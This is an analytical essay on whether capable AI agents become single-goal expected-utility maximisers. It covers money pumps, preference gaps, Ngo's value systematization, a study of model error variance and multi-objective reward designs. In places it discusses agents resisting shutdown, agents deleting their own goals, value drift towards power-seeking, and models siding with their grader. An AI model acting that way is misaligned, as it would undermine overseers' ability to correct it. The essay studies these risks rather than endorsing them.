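Suppose a tenant's preferences among three flats form the cycle described earlier. She prefers flat 1 to flat 2, flat 2 to flat 3, and flat 3 to flat 1, and she would pay £10 for any swap to a flat she prefers. She lives in flat 1, and her landlord makes her three offers.

| Offer | Her flat afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Swap flat 1 for flat 3 | Flat 3 | £10 |
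| Swap flat 3 for flat 2 | Flat 2 | £20 |
| Swap flat 2 for flat 1 | Flat 1 | £30 |

She preferred every swap to staying put, but she is now back where she began with £30 less. Philosophers call this a money pump because the landlord can repeat the swaps and take more of her money.

A tenant who plans ahead can escape this version. If she knows that three offers are coming and that a refusal ends them, she can see that accepting flat 2 would lead her back to flat 1. She prefers flat 3 to flat 1, so she stops at flat 3, having paid £10. A good money-pump argument must therefore show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it knew in advance what it was facing (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*).

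A different set of offers does this. On Monday the tenant can pay £10 to keep flat 1. If she doesn't, on Tuesday she can take flat 2 for nothing or wait, and on Wednesday she can have either flat 3 or flat 1 for nothing. She reasons backwards. On Wednesday she would take flat 3, so on Tuesday she would be choosing between flats 2 and 3, and she would take flat 2. On Monday, then, she is choosing between flat 1 for £10 and flat 2 for nothing, so she pays. Yet she could have kept flat 1 for nothing by waiting until Wednesday.

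This is a convincing argument against cyclic preferences. How much pressure a real agent is under to remove them depends on how often it receives such offers and how hard it would be to sort out its preferences.

### An agent that can't decide

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) sets out a more general argument about AI, which has two premises. The first is that certain theorems prove that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility risks choosing a plan that is worse in some way it cares about and better in none. The second is that advanced agents won't choose such plans. If both are true, advanced agents will act like expected-utility maximisers. Writers who accept this conclusion often expect such agents to seek power and resist being shut down.

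Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem ties expected utility to their four conditions on preferences, but it is not about losses. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs about probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns plans that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

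Money-pump arguments link preferences to losses, but they are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson offers one for each of the four conditions, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume the fourth, completeness. An agent with gaps in its ranking could therefore resist them all.

The woman choosing between a vet's practice and an orchestra has such a gap. Suppose she holds the vet's improved offer, which pays an extra £500 a year, and can swap it for the orchestra's offer, then swap that for the vet's original one. She has no preference between the offers in either swap, so she might accept both swaps and end up £500 a year worse off.

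Unlike the tenant's preferences, hers don't push her into this loss, since she can refuse either swap without giving up anything she prefers. Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a policy of never settling for an option worse than one it has already turned down. The woman has given up the improved offer, so under this policy she keeps the orchestra job rather than swap it for the original offer.

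Thornley proves that the policy never makes her act against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards. Suppose she gives up option A and must then choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, under the policy she must take C. This goes against her preferences only if C is worse than B, and therefore also worse than A. But then she would have seen at the start that both later options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

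The policy requires an agent to remember which offers it has refused. It allows a woman who has never had the improved offer to swap the orchestra for the original vet's job, but not a woman who turned the improved offer down. An observer who doesn't know what each woman has refused could easily mistake this for inconsistency.

### A committee with vetoes

Four years earlier, Wentworth had drawn a similar conclusion from gaps in *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019). He imagines two people who order one pizza and must both agree to any change. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But they won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse, because one of them would object. A person who was indifferent between the toppings would make either swap.

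Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any ranking that has gaps but no cycles, provided the number of options is finite. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it. We can picture the woman with two job offers as a committee of two, one of whom gives more weight to security and the other to music. Wentworth guesses that people in general are closer to such a committee than to a single maximiser, partly because their preferences depend on how they reached their present situation. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia.

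A committee with vetoes avoids paying to end up back where it started, but it can miss gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives the example of a trader who refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would have left him with an extra mushroom.

This kind of loss changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023), he credits Nate Soares with persuading him that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them. The example is again a shared pizza, with these utilities:

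| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each of these switches is offered half the time. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom and anchovy equally often, which gives David an average of 2 and John an average of 1.5. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they eat anchovy and pepperoni equally often, and their averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

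If the second situation comes up three times as often as the first, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a randomized contract in which John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one third. They eat anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Once the contract has settled which vetoes remain, repeated bargains of this kind should leave the pair with a single ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps of this sort are unstable, because an agent with them can do better by committing to a more complete ranking.

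They list several weak points in their argument. The diners judge each swap without thinking about later ones, yet they think ahead when they sign the contract. The diners also need to agree on how likely each offer is, or they may find no contract they both like.

Thornley disputes the first of these. An agent that can plan doesn't have to apply a veto to each trade separately. Under what he calls the Caprice Rule, it compares whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good by every member's standard and better by at least one's, and chooses freely among the rest. If David and John know they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule stops them from keeping the mushroom pizza. They gain from planning without having to rank anchovy against either of the others.

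Wentworth objects that agents seldom know which offers will come. Thornley replies that they can plan with probabilities too. Suppose that after accepting anchovy, the diners have a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer. If they plan to accept it, David can expect 2.5 instead of 1, and John can expect 2, the same as he gets from mushroom, so the rule requires them to swap. If the chance is only 40%, John can expect 1.8, and the rule allows them either to swap or to keep mushroom.

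Filling a gap in advance also doesn't always help an agent that can't plan. If taking B sometimes leads to an improved A, and taking A equally often leads to an improved B, then an agent that commits to either one will miss an improvement half the time, just as it would by choosing at random.

Thornley seems right that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences without loss, but he concedes that it may have no reason to keep them. If an agent with no preference between two options comes to favour one, it will still never do anything that it considered worse before the change. This matters for his project of building machines that have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, and so no reason to give up anything to prevent shutdown. Training might remove this gap, or the agent might see no reason not to remove it itself.

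Even if every gap closed, the agent need not have one simple goal. The ranking that David and John's contract produces still reflects what both like. An agent could value knowledge, music, forests and the comfort of a thousand particular people, each for its own sake, and trade them off at fixed rates without being exploited by a money pump. Inferring one supergoal from one scale requires a further argument that goals tend to become simpler.

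### Would reflection leave only one?

Soares's objection to shard theory concerns what happens when an agent examines its own tendencies. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but some of them might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this mismatch in himself may decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of him, or he may decide that his concern for those in front of him is exaggerated. The strongest feeling doesn't always determine what a person decides. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over.

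Criticising Turner's proposal to train an AI to value diamonds, Soares argues that training it to think well would also give it goals about understanding the world or using its memory efficiently, and that nobody can say which of these goals would survive reflection. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to train in one good value and rely on it to last. But it means only that the outcome is hard to predict, and several goals could still survive, since a person who decides to care about distant people can still care about his friends and his garden.

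*Value systematization* (Ngo 2023) comes closer to an argument for simplicity. It describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Its clearest example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about everyone's total welfare. If she used to value honesty for its own sake, she may now value it only as a means and lie whenever lying is useful. In shard theory's terms, the influences on her decisions have formed a coalition that leaves honesty with almost no power.

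An AI might do the same with values it picked up in training. Ngo suggests that curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources could become a desire for power over the world. Obedience and human morality could become a desire to do what people would have wanted in ideal circumstances. He also considers that an AI's values could merge into a desire for reward, but doubts that this would last. Once training stops, it is unclear what "getting high reward" means, so an agent that keeps merging its values should move towards a goal that still makes sense outside training.

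An agent's tendency to simplify its values competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep the values it already has. People simplify their morals much more readily than their taste in food, and few accept every conclusion of utilitarianism. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be even more conservative than people, because they have larger networks and more data and so less need to compress what they know.

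Values can also become narrower. If an AI that wants resources is trained further in settings where money is the only resource, wanting money earns as much reward as wanting resources in general. If wanting money is the simpler goal, it may replace the original one. The same process can reduce the number of goals, because once most of an agent's values have merged, a leftover value that doesn't fit the rest makes the set more complicated, and training may remove it.

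One commenter asked why an agent that values three things for their own sake would replace them with a single principle covering all three, since it would gain nothing by its present standards. The commenter argued that the agent might use the principle as a shortcut, but should keep checking the results against the original three values. Ngo answered that the original values often don't settle what to do. Someone whose rules are "don't lie" and "don't hurt people" has no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and a broader principle supplies one.

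That gives an agent a reason to settle conflicts, but it can do so without a broad principle. Another commenter pointed out that a person can add an exception, such as "lie if a murderer asks where your friend is". Chess experts refine their rules this way, and the rules become more detailed as the players improve. An agent with plenty of memory could do the same and end up with values that are consistent but more complicated than those it started with. Ngo's account, which he calls speculative, makes simplification plausible, but greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to require it.

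### Do better models make steadier mistakes?

If capability tends to turn a model into a consistent pursuer of some goal, its remaining mistakes should become more systematic as it improves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a model should write exactly 100 words. If it always writes 110, its bias is 10, and its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. If it writes 90 words half the time and 110 the other half, its average is right, so the whole error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 100 and 120, the bias²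 and the variance are both 100, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

The researchers usually gave each model the same question at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. On questions that the models reasoned about for longer, more of the error came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic, although about as accurate.

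As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, but their errors on the hardest questions became more erratic or stayed the same, though the results were noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to move there reliably.

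Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements don't support a conclusion this strong. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, that share rises from 20% to 67%.

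The measure also concerns mistakes rather than goals. A chess player who wants only to win may still blunder differently in every game, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer may just have a false belief. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear targets, and that a badly chosen training objective could become the main source of error as skill improves. The o3 checkpoints that increasingly sided with their grader may be an example.

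The study is still useful evidence against the idea that consistency comes automatically with capability. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent that acts in the world can't usually average several attempts, because the first may do something irreversible, such as deleting files. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may correct themselves better.

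### Giving each goal its own learner

To keep several goals in one agent, a designer could give each goal a separate learning module. This would work much like the separate values for food and water in the Reward Bases model. Hamidi and Deacon cite work by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents with several competing "selves" outperformed agents with a single scalar reward in complex, changing environments. The advantage should shrink in a stable environment, because separate values help only when needs change.

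Modules can also mislead the agent if each one's values are calculated as if it will control later choices. Suppose one road leads to a fork, with food worth 10 on the left and water worth 10 on the right, and the agent has time to reach only one of them. Another road leads to a farm with food worth 6 and water worth 6. The food module values the first road at 10, based on a left turn, and the water module values it at 10, based on a right turn. Their total of 20 exceeds the farm's 12, but the agent will get only 10. A single learner trained on the sum of the two rewards would choose the farm. Modules can avoid the mistake by learning from what the whole agent does at the fork, but each module's values then depend on the others, which makes the modules less separate.

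Designers also have to decide how to combine the goals. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert (2021), in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, favour methods that protect whichever goal is doing worst. Their "soft maximin" approach gives less weight to each further gain in a goal, and exponentially more weight to losses as they grow. One simple function of this kind scores a gain of x as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ. The table compares four plans for an agent with two goals.

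| Change in each goal | Plain sum | Smaller change | Sum after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −3 | 7 | −3 | −16.7 |
| +10 and −1 | 9 | −1 | 0.7 |
| +2 and +1 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum is higher for +10 and −1, despite the loss. The transformed sum is higher for the plan that improves both goals a little. If that plan isn't available, an agent using the transformed sum still chooses +10 and −1 over doing nothing, whereas an agent that judged plans only by the lower of the two changes would do nothing. Smith and colleagues wanted this flexibility because moral choices often involve some loss whichever option is chosen. In a toy problem called BreakableBottles, their agent found a solution faster than an agent that had to reach a safety threshold before it could pursue anything else.

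The agent still ranks its options by one number, but a commenter said that keeping the separate scores lets people see why the agent favours a plan and change how it combines the scores while it is running.

Smith and colleagues also warn that an agent whose goals conflict may have an incentive to delete one of them. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 from profit and lose 3 from pollution. Deleting the goal of avoiding pollution would raise its future score from 7 to 10. Whether the agent has a reason to do this depends on which goals it uses to judge the change. Deletion is bad by its present goals, because it would then pollute more. But an agent that only predicts its future reward would count deletion as an improvement. In a milder case, a goal never changes any decision because the others always outweigh it. Deleting that goal would simplify the agent without altering its behaviour,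 at least until circumstances arose in which the goal would have changed a decision.

### Rewarding the airport

The more goals a designer lists, the more likely some of them are really means to an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that mistaking a means for an end, even slightly, can ruin an agent's behaviour. Their example has three states, which we can think of as an ordinary day, a day at the airport and a day on holiday.

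Suppose an AI assistant plans a woman's time. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day at the airport −1 and a day on holiday 20. After each holiday she returns to ordinary life for an average of 15 days before she can travel again. A full cycle therefore lasts about 17 days and is worth 19, or 1.12 a day, which is the best the assistant can do for her.

Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that a day at the airport is worth +1.5. It calculates that the holiday cycle is worth 21.5 over 17 days, or 1.26 a day, while staying at the airport is worth 1.5 a day, so it keeps her at the airport for good. She gets −1 a day, the worst possible result in the example, even though the assistant correctly believes that a holiday is more than 13 times as good as an airport.

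A machine can easily make this kind of mistake when it learns what people want from their choices. Marklund and colleagues describe someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people choose whatever is more rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people instead choose by looking ahead, and the method compares single steps, it learns each state's value instead of its reward. In the holiday example, it would score the airport 16.8 points above an ordinary day and the holiday 18.9 points above. When people compare longer stretches of time, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

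The proof of severe harm applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best outcomes can't happen often and the agent can repeat an unpleasant step towards them at will. The game-playing agent that collected more keys than it could use made a milder version of the same mistake.

The error would do much less harm if the assistant's goal of being at airports could be satisfied. If only the first day of each visit earned the mistaken 1.5, the assistant would gain nothing from a second, and the woman would get her holiday.

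### Do several goals hold an agent back?

Smith and colleagues hope that giving an AI several goals will keep it from pursuing any one of them to excess. An AI told only to make people happy might keep them in a comfortable cage. One that also valued their freedom would see a drawback, but whether it rejected the plan would depend on how it combined the two goals. If the cage adds 100 to happiness and takes 5 from freedom, a plain sum gives +95 and the AI builds the cage. With the transformation in the table, the gain counts for 4.6 and the loss for −147, so the AI doesn't build it.

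That protection depends on the units. If the designer measured freedom on a scale 100 times coarser, the same loss would be −0.05, and the transformation would leave it at about −0.05. The AI would then build the cage. Smith and colleagues regard this calibration as a key unsolved problem. A list of goals also doesn't protect anything left off it, and with many goals the agent's compromise becomes harder to predict.

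Having several goals doesn't make an agent want fewer resources. If an agent values factories and forests, both without limit, and maximises their weighted sum, it has a use for every field it can get, so it wants all of them. This is true even with diminishing returns. If its utility is ln(factory land) + ln(forest land), doubling both adds about 1.39, whether it starts with two fields or two million. The gain from each extra field becomes tiny, but the agent still benefits from taking the field unless doing so has some drawback.

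By contrast, an agent with satiable goals, such as 100 fields of forest and 100 of factories, gains nothing from another field once it has met them. Homeostatic drives work this way, and Smith and colleagues list goals with an upper limit among the options designers should study. A firm constraint, such as never using more than 200 fields, also restrains the agent, even if its other goals have no limit. Hamidi and Deacon think drives in living things are closer to constraints, because a body that gets too hot or too dry dies, however well its other needs are met.

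Neither is a complete safeguard. An agent that wants exactly 100 fields may keep buying spares in case of flooding, like the squirrel that keeps gathering nuts. To stop it, the designer would have to specify how sure the agent needs to be, or penalize it for taking precautions. A constraint on land also doesn't limit the agent's use of water.
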